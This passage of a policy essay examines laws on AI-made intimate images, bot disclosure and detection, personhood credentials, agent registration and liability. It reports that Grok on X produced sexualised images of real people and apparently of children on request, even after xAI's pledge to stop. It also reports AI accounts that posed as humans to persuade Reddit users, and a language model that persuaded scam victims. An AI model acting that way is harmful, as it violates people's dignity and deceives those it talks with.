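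The Act gives victims no right to sue a platform that ignores them, though accounts differ on this. Victims can complain to the FTC, as its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains, and a criminal court must order a convicted offender to pay restitution. The confusion may come from an older federal law that lets people sue whoever disclosed an intimate image of them. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* mentions bills that would extend that right to AI-made images. Those bills would have been unnecessary if the new Act had already created such a right.

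In September 2026 a court passed the first sentence in a case under the Take It Down Act. James Strahler received 15 years for crimes that involved real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence against many victims, according to *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026). The Act's maximum terms are much shorter, so his sentence is a poor guide to what someone would get for posting one deepfake.

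### Assessing and reducing risk

Removal duties apply to individual images of individual victims. The EU's Digital Services Act also requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to address wider risks from their services. Every year they must assess the serious risks, take reasonable steps to reduce them, and pay for an independent audit. The European Commission supervises these companies and can fine them up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover.

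In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, the European Commission accused Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from millions of scam advertisements, some of which used AI to impersonate public figures. The Commission objected more to Meta's failure to study the scammers' repeated tactics or learn from its own first four risk reports than to any one advertisement. It wants Meta to take measures such as verifying advertisers and exchanging warnings with banks. These could hinder the invented fraud ring if it advertised its fake investment site, but the ring finds its victims through private chats. The finding is still preliminary, though the Commission opened the case in April 2024.

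Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess risks, keep illegal content away from users, and take it down swiftly once they know about it. The regulator, Ofcom, describes its job as judging whether companies "have taken appropriate steps" to protect people, and it doesn't order them to delete particular posts. Ofcom can therefore deal with a badly designed system that produces thousands of illegal images, but a victim who wants one picture deleted still has to ask the platform.

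### Labels showing where an image came from

California's AI Transparency Act requires AI generators to embed hidden labels in their output. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, extends the act to platforms with more than 2 million monthly users from 1 January 2027. These platforms must check files for origin data that follows a widely used technical standard, let users see it, and not knowingly remove it. The EU's AI Act also requires generators to mark their output. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave generators on the market before August 2026 until 2 December to comply.

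| Law | What a platform must do | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (US) | Remove reported intimate images | 48 hours after a valid request | About $53,000 per violation | FTC |
| Digital Services Act (EU) | Act on reports; the largest platforms also assess and reduce risks | "Timely" for reports, yearly for risk assessments | 6% of worldwide turnover | Commission for the largest platforms, national regulators for others |
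| Online Safety Act (UK) | Assess risks, limit illegal content and take it down | "Swiftly" once the platform knows | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | Ofcom |
| AI Transparency Act (California) | Show origin data and preserve it | No deadline for individual files | $5,000 per violation | Attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel |

Labels are useful when the harm comes from deception. A voter who learns that a speech is fake can ignore it. A woman whose colleagues are passing around a fake nude gains much less from a label, because the picture humiliates her even if everyone knows a machine made it. Hidden data in the label might help police find the tool that made the picture, but a screenshot usually loses that data, and someone running a modified open model can switch the labelling off.

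### Grok on X

The largest known case began on X, the social network that Elon Musk's AI company xAI bought in 2025. xAI's chatbot, Grok, has an account on X. In late 2025, users found they could reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok to undress the person in it. Grok posted the result publicly, often under the original picture. The same group therefore owned both the image generator and the network that spread its output.

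Vergnolle writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That number is an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Its researchers examined 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X in 11 days around the new year. From that sample, they estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The 23,000 figure rests on about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could move it by a fifth in either direction. The group also counted people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, and some of those pictures would be legal, though even a much lower number would be appalling for 11 days.

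X first limited Grok's image tool to paying subscribers and then, in mid-January, said it had blocked Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, and several regulators were asking questions. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. The European Commission opened its own on 26 January, and Britain's privacy regulator did so on 3 February. Victims could not yet use the TAKE IT DOWN Act to make X remove the pictures, because its 48-hour removal rule did not start until May.

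The formal cases have moved much more slowly than the public outcry. Ofcom's researchers tested X and Grok in February and March from accounts Ofcom managed, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation. Ofcom was still gathering evidence in October, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had discovered that accounts with no proof of age could sometimes reach pornography on X, and X fixed this when told. Ofcom then set aside the child-access part of the case, without a finding, to concentrate on illegal content. The Commission's case was still open in early December. This is not unusual, since the Commission took two years to first fine X in an earlier case.

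X's restrictions also did not fully work. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that explicit material was still available on Grok's own service. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, describes findings that Grok still made sexualised images even when users said the people in them had not consented.

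The EU's requirement that large platforms assess their risks should have identified the problem before it started. Vergnolle examined X's three annual risk reports and found that none of them assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X a "low risk item". She argues that Grok was either part of X's service or a related system, and that the Commission should rule that platforms can't simply choose to leave out a built-in product. She is right about the weakness, which affects any law that lets a company decide what to examine. The Digital Omnibus, the EU law that also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, partly fixes it. Its preamble treats a large platform's risk assessment as the first place to examine an AI system built into that platform.

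Ofcom (2026) explained in February that Britain's Online Safety Act covers images that users can share with one another, but generally not those a chatbot makes for one person without searching the internet. If Grok made an image undressing a woman in a public reply on X, Ofcom could investigate. If someone made the same image in the separate Grok app and saved it to a phone, Ofcom could not investigate its creation. It could at most investigate whether the app kept children from accessing pornography.

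### Images made with modified open models

No company can switch off a model that people run on their own computers. *Deepfakes on Demand*, an Oxford Internet Institute study (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), found almost 35,000 downloadable variants of image generators adapted to depict identifiable people. Women were the targets of 96 per cent of them. Making one took as few as 20 photographs, a good graphics card and 15 minutes. Users had downloaded the variants almost 15 million times since November 2022.

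These download figures are hard to compare with Grok's output because one download might produce a thousand pictures or none, and some variants had innocent uses. Still, 15 million downloads over roughly two years is about 20,000 a day, while Grok was making an estimated 270,000 sexualised images a day. Grok probably produced so many because people could use it without leaving X and needed no special hardware or software. But xAI could also have stopped most of it within hours.

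Repositories can make the modified models harder to find. Civitai, which hosted most of the variants in the Oxford study, banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. Two months later, 404 Media reported that users had put more than 5,000 of these models on Hugging Face. When banned models remain available elsewhere, the social network where someone posts a picture may be the only company left that can act. Its duty to remove the picture is the same whichever model made it, and this is the best argument for regulating platforms as well as companies further up the chain.

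### What removal achieves

A legal deadline can greatly affect whether a platform responds at all. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), researchers at the University of Michigan and elsewhere posted 50 AI-made nude images on X from accounts they controlled. They reported half as copyright violations and half under X's own policy on non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 images in the copyright group within 25 hours, but none of the others in more than three weeks. X could be held liable under American copyright law if it ignored a notice, while its nudity policy was voluntary. The experiment was small and involved one platform, but it suggests that the TAKE IT DOWN Act could help many victims just by penalizing platforms that ignore their requests.

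Forty-eight hours is still a long time online. Suppose a fake nude would eventually get 10,000 views, and half of the remaining views come in every six hours. Removing it two hours after posting would prevent about 7,900 views, while removing it after 48 hours would prevent about 40. The legal deadline also runs from the victim's request, which may come days after everyone at her school has seen the image. Late removal still helps, since it may keep the picture from a future employer who searches for her name.

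Copies are another problem. Platforms often look for them by hash matching, in which software reduces an image to a short code and compares it with codes for known images. Some methods recognise a picture even after someone resizes or slightly crops it. The Act mentions only "identical" copies that the platform knows about, and does not clearly require it to block the same picture if someone uploads it again. Lists of known images also cannot include new ones, which a generator can make from the same photograph in seconds. Ofcom proposed hash matching for intimate images in 2025, and Ofcom (2026) warned companies in September that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of such images.

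Private messages are harder still. The Act exempts email but not messaging apps, and its definition of a platform mentions "messages", so courts may have to decide which apps it covers. If an app encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them, the company can't find a picture that the victim never received. It could scan pictures on users' phones before they are sent, but many people would reasonably object to software that inspects everything they send.

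The TAKE IT DOWN Act also encourages platforms to remove too much. Its criminal provisions have exceptions for matters of public concern, medical education and reports of crime, but its removal provisions have none of these. A platform that deletes a lawful picture in good faith is immune from claims over the deletion. If it thinks a request has a one in twenty chance of being valid, refusing carries an expected penalty of up to $2,650, while complying costs almost nothing. Copyright law lets the uploader object and sue over knowingly false claims, but the Act doesn't, so a politician could use it against an embarrassing photograph. The EU's design is better because it makes platforms give reasons for a removal and hear complaints about it.

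### Harm without a post

Some victims suffer before anyone publishes an image. A blackmailer can send a fake nude to the woman it depicts and demand money. The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes such threats a crime, but there is no post for a platform to remove. A boy who makes fake nudes of his classmates and shows them to people on his phone doesn't use a platform at all.

British law already covered publishing intimate images of people without their consent. Since 6 February 2026, it has also been an offence to create such an image or ask for one. The EU is banning nudification apps themselves, an approach that ComplexDiscovery says "sits a step earlier in the supply chain". The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

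Under the new ban, a company may not sell or supply an AI system intended to make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. If such output from a general image generator is foreseeable and reproducible, the company must take reasonable precautions before supplying it, such as cleaning the training data or filtering requests. The AI Act's highest fines apply, up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

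Before legislators settled the text, AlgorithmWatch (2026), a campaign group, warned that the ban might reach too far into open-source AI. Under the final preamble, which partly addresses this concern, safeguards have to withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them "without significant technical modification", and what a developer must do after misuse depends partly on how it released the system. A developer that publishes an image model with decent safeguards is therefore probably not breaking the law if somebody later fine-tunes them away. The person who uploads the altered version for undressing people is breaking the law, but enforcement depends on identifying them.

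The ban has other gaps. It covers only realistic depictions of intimate parts or sexual activity, so it does not cover fake pictures of women in bikinis, which Grok made in large numbers. The TAKE IT DOWN Act's definition of an intimate image has much the same limit. The AI Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes, so a boy who makes such images on his phone is left to ordinary criminal law.

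Vergnolle wonders whether Europe needed another law when it could have enforced the Digital Services Act vigorously. That is a fair question about Grok on X, but the new ban does add something for standalone undressing apps, which are not large social networks and have no duty to assess systemic risks. It won't add much without regulators to enforce it. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament complained in November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce it. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading on their platforms, according to Euronews' *EU ban on sexualised AI deepfakes takes effect* (2026). App stores and advertising networks may be the quickest way to cut these apps off from customers.

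### Election deepfakes and the First Amendment

American legislators can't simply extend these duties to every harmful fake. California tried in 2024 with two laws on election deepfakes, after Musk shared a parody advertisement that imitated Kamala Harris's voice. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove certain deceptive election content within 72 hours of a report and to label other examples. AB 2839 let people sue those who distributed such content close to an election. The advertisement's maker, Christopher Kohls, challenged both laws, and X joined the case against AB 2655.

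Judge John Mendez struck down both laws in August 2025. He held that Section 230, which shields platforms from liability for users' posts, overrode AB 2655, so he did not need to decide whether that law also violated the First Amendment. He ruled that AB 2839 did violate it, because the law singled out speech by its content and was much broader than necessary. He thought the usual remedy for false political speech was more speech. AB 2839 exempted labelled parody, but he had noted in an earlier ruling that the required label would have filled the entire screen in Kohls's video.

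That remedy works badly for sexual deepfakes. Harris's campaign could tell voters that the advertisement was fake, but a woman who announces that a nude picture of her is fake only draws more attention to it. Courts also face a narrower question, because they can decide whether she consented without judging a political message. The highest courts of Illinois, Vermont and Minnesota have upheld laws against publishing real intimate images without consent, largely on privacy grounds. The same reasoning should extend to convincing fakes, though a court might treat them differently because they reveal no actual secret. Section 230 is a smaller obstacle to the TAKE IT DOWN Act than to a state law, because Congress can make exceptions to its own statutes. The Act must still satisfy the First Amendment, and its removal rules are more vulnerable than its criminal ban because they include no exception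 for newsworthy pictures and no right to object.

Laws against the tools face the same problem. Minnesota passed a ban on undressing technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block it. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, calls Grok's behaviour shameful but thinks xAI is right that the law is far too broad. A ban limited to tools marketed for undressing people would be easier to defend in court, but it might not cover Grok, which xAI offers as a general assistant.

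## Detecting and labelling automated accounts

Some rules deal with who or what is behind an account, whatever it posts, because a platform can't always detect deception from the content. It can recognise a fake nude by looking at it, but not the messages in the invented fraud case, since "How was your weekend?" is a harmless thing for a friend to write. The deception is that the friend doesn't exist and one ring operates all 2,000 accounts.

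An automated account, or bot, is run by software, either openly or while posing as a person. Many are useful, such as those that post earthquake warnings or train delays, so few legislators want to ban them all. "Bot law" can mean any of four rules, which bind different people.

| Rule | Who has the duty | What a user would learn | Why the fraud ring might escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Whoever runs or builds the bot | This account is a program | It lies |
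| Detection and labelling | The platform | The platform thinks this account is a program | Its accounts behave like people |
| Proof of personhood | Every user | A real person obtained a credential for this account | It rents credentials |
| Agent identifiers | Whoever sends out an AI agent | Which person or company answers for the agent | It doesn't register |

### Disclosure by the operator

In July 2019 California became the first American state to require some bots to disclose that they are bots. *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, as published by Public.Law, prohibits using a bot to communicate online with a person in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity. The ban applies only if the operator is also trying to deceive the person about the content of the message in order to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote. An operator who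 clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

These conditions make the law very narrow. It doesn't cover a bot that spreads false rumours about a vaccine, because the bot isn't selling anything or trying to influence a vote. According to Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019), the law counts an account as a bot only if a person is responsible for almost none of its posts and actions, so it may not cover an account that a person and a program share. The law also exempts platforms. People deceived by a bot can't sue under it, though Mondaq's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* suggests that they or a regulator might be able to use the state's unfair competition law. The fraud ring may well be breaking the bot law, but its members already risk prison for fraud.

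A 2025 bill to widen California's bot disclosure law, AB 410, would have extended the disclosure requirement to anyone who uses a bot to communicate autonomously with another person, according to MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs*. The bill passed the Assembly but stalled in a Senate committee on 29 August (LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025)). DLA Piper (2026) considers New Jersey's and Maine's laws broader than California's. New Jersey's covers the sale or advertising of merchandise and real estate, and Maine's covers trade with consumers generally.

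The newer state laws mostly deal with chatbots that companies run under their own names. By April 2026, Nebraska had become the fourth state that year to pass one, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026). Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026) describes two that Governor Newsom signed in the autumn. AB 1609 requires businesses with more than $500 million in revenue to tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot and to offer them a human agent during business hours. SB 1119 forbids companion chatbots for children from claiming to be human. These laws should work fairly well because companies such as banks and toy makers are easy to find and have reputations to protect. They have little effect on covert accounts, whose operators hide their identities.

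### Europe's duty on the company that builds the bot

The EU instead puts the main duty on the AI system's provider. Under paragraph 1 of the European Commission's *Article 50*, providers must design systems meant to interact directly with people so that those people are told they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to CMS's *EU AI Act transparency real world examples*.

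The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) cover bots on social networks. People must be told that they are dealing with an AI system by their first interaction, and a line in the terms of service or a hidden digital mark is not enough. The system must also disclose that it is AI when someone asks. The exception for obvious cases applies only where an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt that the system is AI.

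In the fraud case, the small software firm that sells the marketing tool is a provider. It would have to build the tool so that each of the 2,000 accounts told people they were talking to a program, which would ruin the scheme. This duty applies even if the firm is outside the EU, as long as it offers the tool there. A ring that wrote its own software would probably become a provider too, but it would ignore the duty.

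Under the guidelines, the duty doesn't cover messages that a person properly reviews and sends, such as a customer-service reply drafted with AI, but it still applies if a person merely could have reviewed them. If the ring's accounts send 100,000 messages a day and each takes five seconds to check, the ring would need about 17 people working eight-hour shifts. At the same rate, a small political campaign with a dozen accounts could review its 600 daily messages in 50 minutes, and the duty wouldn't apply.

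This article covers open-source bots but not someone who publishes only a model's weights, because a model by itself is a component and not a complete AI system. The Commission only encourages such developers to help. It also "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve labels, but a platform that only hosts other people's posts has no duty under this article. The Digital Services Act partly fills that gap by requiring the largest platforms to consider fake and automated use of their services when they assess risks. Neither law requires a platform to label every bot.

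### X's blue checkmark

A platform can make the problem worse by vouching for accounts it hasn't checked. Twitter used to give blue checkmarks to prominent accounts after confirming who owned them. After Elon Musk bought the company, now called X, anyone could get one by paying for a subscription. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision of this kind under the Digital Services Act. EU Law Radar's *Commission Decision, X (formerly Twitter)* attributes €45 million of the fine to the checkmark and the rest to failures on advertising records and researchers' access to data.

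The Commission did not publish the decision, but a committee of the US House of Representatives did. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, quotes the Commission's reasoning. X had kept the look and wording of the old mark while giving "verified" status to anonymous subscribers. Its staff spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds reviewing each application. A user needed three clicks, a pop-up window and a separate help page to learn what the mark meant. X also showed subscribers' replies more prominently. The Commission concluded that the design deceived users, which Article 25 of the Act forbids.

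The decision does not oblige X to find bots or check anyone's identity. *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025), from the Polish regulator UKE, explains that the Act doesn't require platforms to verify users. X could therefore address the complaint by changing the label. By July 2026 it had relabelled the accounts from "verified" to "premium" while continuing its appeal against the fine, according to The Star's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). The new label is accurate, but it doesn't show whether a person is behind an account. If a subscription costs $8 a month, the ring could buy 2,000 of them for $16,000 a month and also get more prominent replies.

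### What detectors look for

Bot detectors mostly use three kinds of evidence. The first is an account's behaviour, including how often it posts, at what hours, how regularly, and how quickly it replies. The second is links between accounts, since bots may follow one another, promote the same website or sign in from the same equipment. The third is the text itself, which may contain repeated phrases or statistical traces of a language model.

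Language models have weakened evidence from text the most. Older bots sent the same advertisement thousands of times, whereas a model can write a different message for every victim. Models can also help disguise an account's behaviour by controlling when it replies and when it stays quiet. Links between accounts are harder to hide because the accounts have to cooperate to be useful. Accounts in a scam ring can vary their small talk, but they all eventually send people to the same investment site.

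In 2023 Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer described a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT, many of them promoting cryptocurrency sites. They found it partly by luck, because some accounts had mistakenly posted the model's refusals, which a more careful operator would have filtered out. Existing detectors could not reliably separate these accounts from human ones, but the accounts followed and replied to one another in a dense cluster.

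Detectors that examine text alone have done badly. In 2023, OpenAI released a tool for recognising AI-written text, which it reported caught 26 per cent of such text and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human writing. It withdrew the tool within six months because of its low accuracy. Short messages are especially difficult because they contain few words to analyse. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel and colleagues, 2025) tested popular safety filters on romance-scam conversations, and the filters detected none of them.

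Detectors that combine several kinds of evidence do better than those that use only one. On TwiBot-22, a research collection of a million Twitter accounts, the best of 35 detectors classified about 80 per cent of accounts correctly. But Feng and colleagues showed in *What Does the Bot Say?* (2024) that the performance of existing detectors fell by up to 29.6 per cent when language models rewrote bots' profiles and posts. Hays and colleagues found in 2023 that detectors trained on one collection often did poorly on another. All these tests predate the models of 2026, so a platform can't assume that its detector will do as well on today's accounts.

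Platforms have better evidence of automation than outside researchers, because they can see sign-ins, devices and private contacts, but they publish little about how well they use it. Fabbri reports that X had rejected 95.8 per cent of researchers' applications for data by May 2024. Under the plan described in the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X will give eligible researchers free access to public data and stop using its contract terms to forbid automated collection. X has six months to make these changes, and an independent audit will follow. A panel of national regulators considered the plan insufficient, mainly because of the audit. If the plan works, outsiders may be able to measure how many bots X misses.

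### When most of the flags are wrong

Even an accurate bot detector can wrongly flag many people, as the inference providers' fraud detectors can. Suppose a platform has 100 million accounts, of which 5 per cent are automated, and its detector catches 90 per cent of the bots but also flags 2 per cent of the people. It flags 4.5 million of the 5 million bots and 1.9 million of the 95 million people, so 70 per cent of its flags are right. If only 1 per cent of accounts are automated, the same detector flags 900,000 bots and almost 2 million people, and only 31 per cent of its flags are right.

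| Accounts checked | Share automated | Bots flagged | People flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 5% | 4.5 million | 1.9 million | 70% |
| 100 million | 1% | 900,000 | 1.98 million | 31% |
| A suspicious group of 10,000 | 50% | 4,500 | 100 | 98% |

This is called the base-rate problem, because the result depends on how common bots are. For 95 per cent of its flags to be right when 1 per cent of accounts are automated, the platform could wrongly flag no more than about one person in 2,100. If OpenAI's withdrawn text detector had performed on accounts as it did on text, and 5 per cent of accounts were automated, only about 13 per cent of its flags would have been right.

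Nobody outside a platform knows what share of its accounts are bots, and the answer depends partly on how "bot" is defined. A shop owner who schedules a week of posts in advance uses automation, but few people would call the shop's account a bot.

The last row of the table suggests that a detector works better when investigators use it only on accounts linked by something rare, such as a fraudulent website they all recommend. Half of those accounts may be automated, in which case nearly all the accounts it flags will be automated. This is one reason coordinated networks are easier to find than single bots.

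The platform could also respond to a flag with a check instead of a suspension. Suppose 1 per cent of accounts are automated and the platform asks everyone it flags to complete a test that 98 per cent of people and 20 per cent of bots pass. It would then suspend 720,000 bots and about 40,000 people, so 95 per cent of suspensions would be correct. Nearly 2 million people would have had to take the test, which is an inconvenience, but much less serious than losing an account. A law that required platforms to remove every account they suspected would rule out this check. A public label saying "probably automated" also needs care, because a person labelled wrongly may not be believed when they deny it.

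### The Notre Dame test

Researchers at the University of Notre Dame and Dublin City University tested how X, Instagram, Facebook, Threads, TikTok, Mastodon, Reddit and LinkedIn enforced their own bot policies (Radivojevic, McAleer and colleagues, 2024, *Social Media Bot Policies*). They created accounts by hand, then used software to log in and publish a harmless AI-generated post on each platform. On most platforms the post was just the word "test". They checked every two weeks from 10 June to 31 July 2024 for signs that a platform had acted.

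The software eventually posted on all eight platforms. Facebook and Instagram each suspended three accounts before a fourth was able to post. Losing an Instagram account also cut off access to Threads, which then required a phone number. TikTok repeatedly interrupted the software with CAPTCHAs. X, LinkedIn, Mastodon and Reddit did little or nothing to stop it. No platform removed or flagged any of the posts during the seven weeks.

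The paper's conclusion that every platform failed to detect and stop the bots is too harsh on Meta, which suspended six accounts, and on Reddit, where the software broke no rule because it posted only in a private forum the researchers had made. The test also could not show whether platforms recognise AI-written text, since anyone might type "test". For ethical reasons, the accounts never contacted other users, so nobody had cause to report them. A network of 2,000 accounts that all befriend strangers would be much easier for a platform to detect. The test does show that in 2024 a published ban on bots didn't reliably keep out even a simple one.

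Later audits have mostly examined labels on content. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) found that only about half of the TikTok content with AI-made imagery was labelled. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) extends such checks to Instagram, X and YouTube. Even correct labels on every AI-made video would not identify automated accounts, because people may post AI videos and bots may post real ones.

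### Proving that a person exists

Because bots are so hard to detect, some researchers propose that people prove they are human. Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues describe the idea in *Personhood credentials* (2024). An issuer, such as a government, checks that someone is a real person who doesn't already hold one of its credentials, then puts a secret digital key on that person's phone. When a website asks for proof, the phone uses cryptography to show that it holds a valid key without revealing which one.

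Each key produces the same code every time its owner visits a given website, but a different code on every other website. A social network can see that one credential has already opened five accounts and refuse a sixth. It doesn't learn the owner's name, and it can't compare codes with a dating site to find out whether they share a user. If the network bans the owner, they can't return with a new email address.

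Such a credential proves that a real person once passed the issuer's check, but not that the person is honest or is the one typing. The ring could pay people to pass the check and then let a program run the accounts. If the network allows five accounts per credential, the ring needs 400 credentials for its 2,000 accounts. At a rent of $50 a month each, they would cost $240,000 a year, or 8 per cent of the ring's assumed earnings of $3 million. The ring would also have to replace the credentials of anyone the network banned, and people might stop renting theirs out once they were locked out of their own accounts.

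Ordinary checks cost much less to defeat. Researchers at the University of Cambridge reported in 2025 that the average price of verifying a fake account by phone was about $0.26 in the United States and $4.93 in Japan. Verifying 2,000 accounts would therefore cost $520 in the United States or almost $10,000 in Japan. Radivojevic and colleagues describe a $1 yearly fee that X tried for new users in New Zealand and the Philippines in 2023, which would come to $2,000 a year for the same number of accounts. They note that fees may reduce the number of bots but also keep out people in poorer communities.

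Credentials could exclude people too. Hundreds of millions of people have no official identity document, and others have no smartphone or share one with their family. An issuer can use biometrics instead of documents, but collecting them raises privacy concerns. World, a company co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, issues credentials after scanning people's irises, and Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting scans there in March 2024. Having several competing issuers would make it harder for one government or company to shut someone out, but would also let a person collect several credentials.

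The cryptography protects anonymity only if issuers and websites use it properly. A government could require issuers to record which key belongs to whom, and a website could ask for a passport as well once users were accustomed to proving personhood. Dissidents would then be worse off than under today's loose rules. In the United States, a law requiring every user to prove personhood would also face a First Amendment challenge, since the Supreme Court protected anonymous political leaflets in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). A platform could avoid much of this trouble by making the credential optional, for example by offering it to people its detector had flagged.

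### Registering AI agents

An AI agent can book flights or negotiate with suppliers without passing as a person, but the people it deals with need to know who will pay if something goes wrong. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, the legal scholar Hadfield (2026) proposes that governments register such agents and give them public, lasting identifiers. She compares this with company registration. A public register gives an address where a court can send papers, so someone with a claim against a company doesn't have to track down its shareholders.

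An identifier would show which person or company is accountable for an agent. It wouldn't show that the agent is safe, unless legislators also made safety a condition of registration. Hadfield would require businesses to check an agent's registration before dealing with it, much as employers must check that a new hire is allowed to work. The government could then stop a dangerous agent from doing business by revoking its registration, without access to the model or the computer it runs on. That would work even for an agent built on an open-weight model, if enough businesses checked.

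The European Commission's guidelines require agents to disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they act. They also suggest that the digital identity wallets the EU is introducing could hold an agent's credentials, so that people could verify its claims. However, the guidelines aren't binding, and nobody has to register an agent to comply.

Registration works best where the other party has something to lose. A supplier about to ship $50,000 of goods will check who is ordering them, but a lonely man chatting with a stranger won't check a register, and the ring's accounts claim to be people anyway. A platform could check for him by requiring every account to carry either an agent identifier or a personhood credential. Unregistered bots could then operate only with rented credentials, but nobody could keep an unverified account. A lighter version might apply only to accounts that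 send private messages to many strangers.

Criminals could also use shell companies to register agents, as they now do to open bank accounts. A central register that can switch off agents would attract hackers, and revoking an honest firm's registration by mistake might halt its orders for days.

### What coordinated accounts have achieved

The value of these rules depends on whether networks of AI accounts change what people believe or do. There is good evidence that such accounts reach people. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* found that accounts specialising in automated AI content had posted more than 80 per cent of the TikTok search results with AI-made imagery, and more than 15 per cent of those on Instagram. But many of these accounts seem to be run for attention and advertising money, and a high search ranking doesn't show that anyone believed what they saw.

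An experiment on Reddit came closer to measuring persuasion. From late 2024, University of Zurich researchers secretly used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments in a forum where people invite others to change their minds. Some accounts posed as people with relevant experiences, including a trauma counsellor. Forum users award a mark when a comment changes their view, and a draft paper reported that the AI comments earned it three to six times as often as human ones. The researchers abandoned publication after an outcry over the lack of consent. People on the forum had asked for counterarguments, so the figure probably overstates how persuasive bots are elsewhere. Still, the users didn't notice anything wrong until the researchers told the moderators.

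People are generally poor at recognising automated accounts. In a Notre Dame experiment, participants who knew that some of the accounts they were talking to were bots still judged correctly whether an account was a bot or a human only 42 per cent of the time. Relying on users' reports or volunteer moderators is therefore risky.

Covert political networks have had less visible success. In April 2025 Anthropic reported that a commercial operation had used Claude to run more than 100 political personas on X and Facebook. Claude decided when each should comment, like or share. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but nobody showed that they changed anyone's vote. Eady and colleagues (2023) studied Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter and found no meaningful relationship between seeing its posts and changes in attitudes or voting. One per cent of users received 70 per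 cent of the exposure, and they were mostly strong Republicans already. However, people ran many of those accounts by hand, and the accounts didn't hold long private conversations with each target.

The evidence on fraud is more worrying. Gressel and colleagues had volunteers chat for a week with either human operators or a language model. The volunteers trusted the model more, and 46 per cent complied with its eventual request, compared with 18 per cent for the human operators. The study was small and the request was harmless, but the method was almost the same as the ring's. Gressel and colleagues also interviewed people inside the scam business, and estimated from those interviews that 87 per cent of its labour consists of conversations that software could take over.

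This suggests that legislators should worry at least as much about private messages as about public posts, which have received most of the attention. It also weakens the case for relying on disclosure, because the people who run the most harmful accounts have a strong incentive to lie.

### What account rules can do without touching the model

All four rules apply whether a bot uses a hosted model, a modified open one or a script from 2015. A platform can remove the ring's accounts without knowing which model wrote the messages. Downloading another model won't restore those accounts, so the ring has to create new ones and repeat the weeks of conversation that made its victims trust the old ones.

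Some useful limits don't require a platform to tell people from programs. Suppose each of the ring's 2,000 accounts writes to 50 new strangers a day, or 700,000 a week in total. If the platform let new accounts start only five such conversations a week, the ring could reach 10,000. To reach 700,000 again, it would need 140,000 accounts, and a network that size is much easier to find. The limit would inconvenience some honest newcomers, such as a journalist looking for witnesses, but they could ask for an exemption. A legislator worried about fraud could reasonably require large platforms to set limits like these before requiring anyone to show a passport.

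Other harms don't depend on a disguised account. A politician can post AI-written lies under his own name, with a genuine personhood credential. A properly labelled chatbot can give a teenager dangerous advice, and a registered agent can make a ruinous trade. Someone who uses an AI agent to break into a hospital's network doesn't need a social-media profile, and neither does someone who asks a model on his own computer how to make a virus more infectious.

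## Who pays when several companies could have prevented the harm

Families have begun to sue the companies behind chatbots that they blame for deaths and injuries. Courts have to apply old compensation rules to products that several companies may have built together.

### Negligence and product liability

Suppose a hospital uses software that summarises doctors' notes. A developer trained the underlying model, an inference provider runs it, and a software company (the deployer) built the product and sells it to the hospital. One summary leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy. A doctor prescribes penicillin without opening the full notes, and the patient suffers permanent brain damage.

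The patient's family could sue for negligence. Under Judge Learned Hand's formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a company is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm multiplied by its probability. The software company should probably have tested whether its summaries dropped allergies, because the test is cheap and the error can kill. The doctor should probably have looked at the notes. The developer could argue that it can't test a general model for every omission that matters in every profession.

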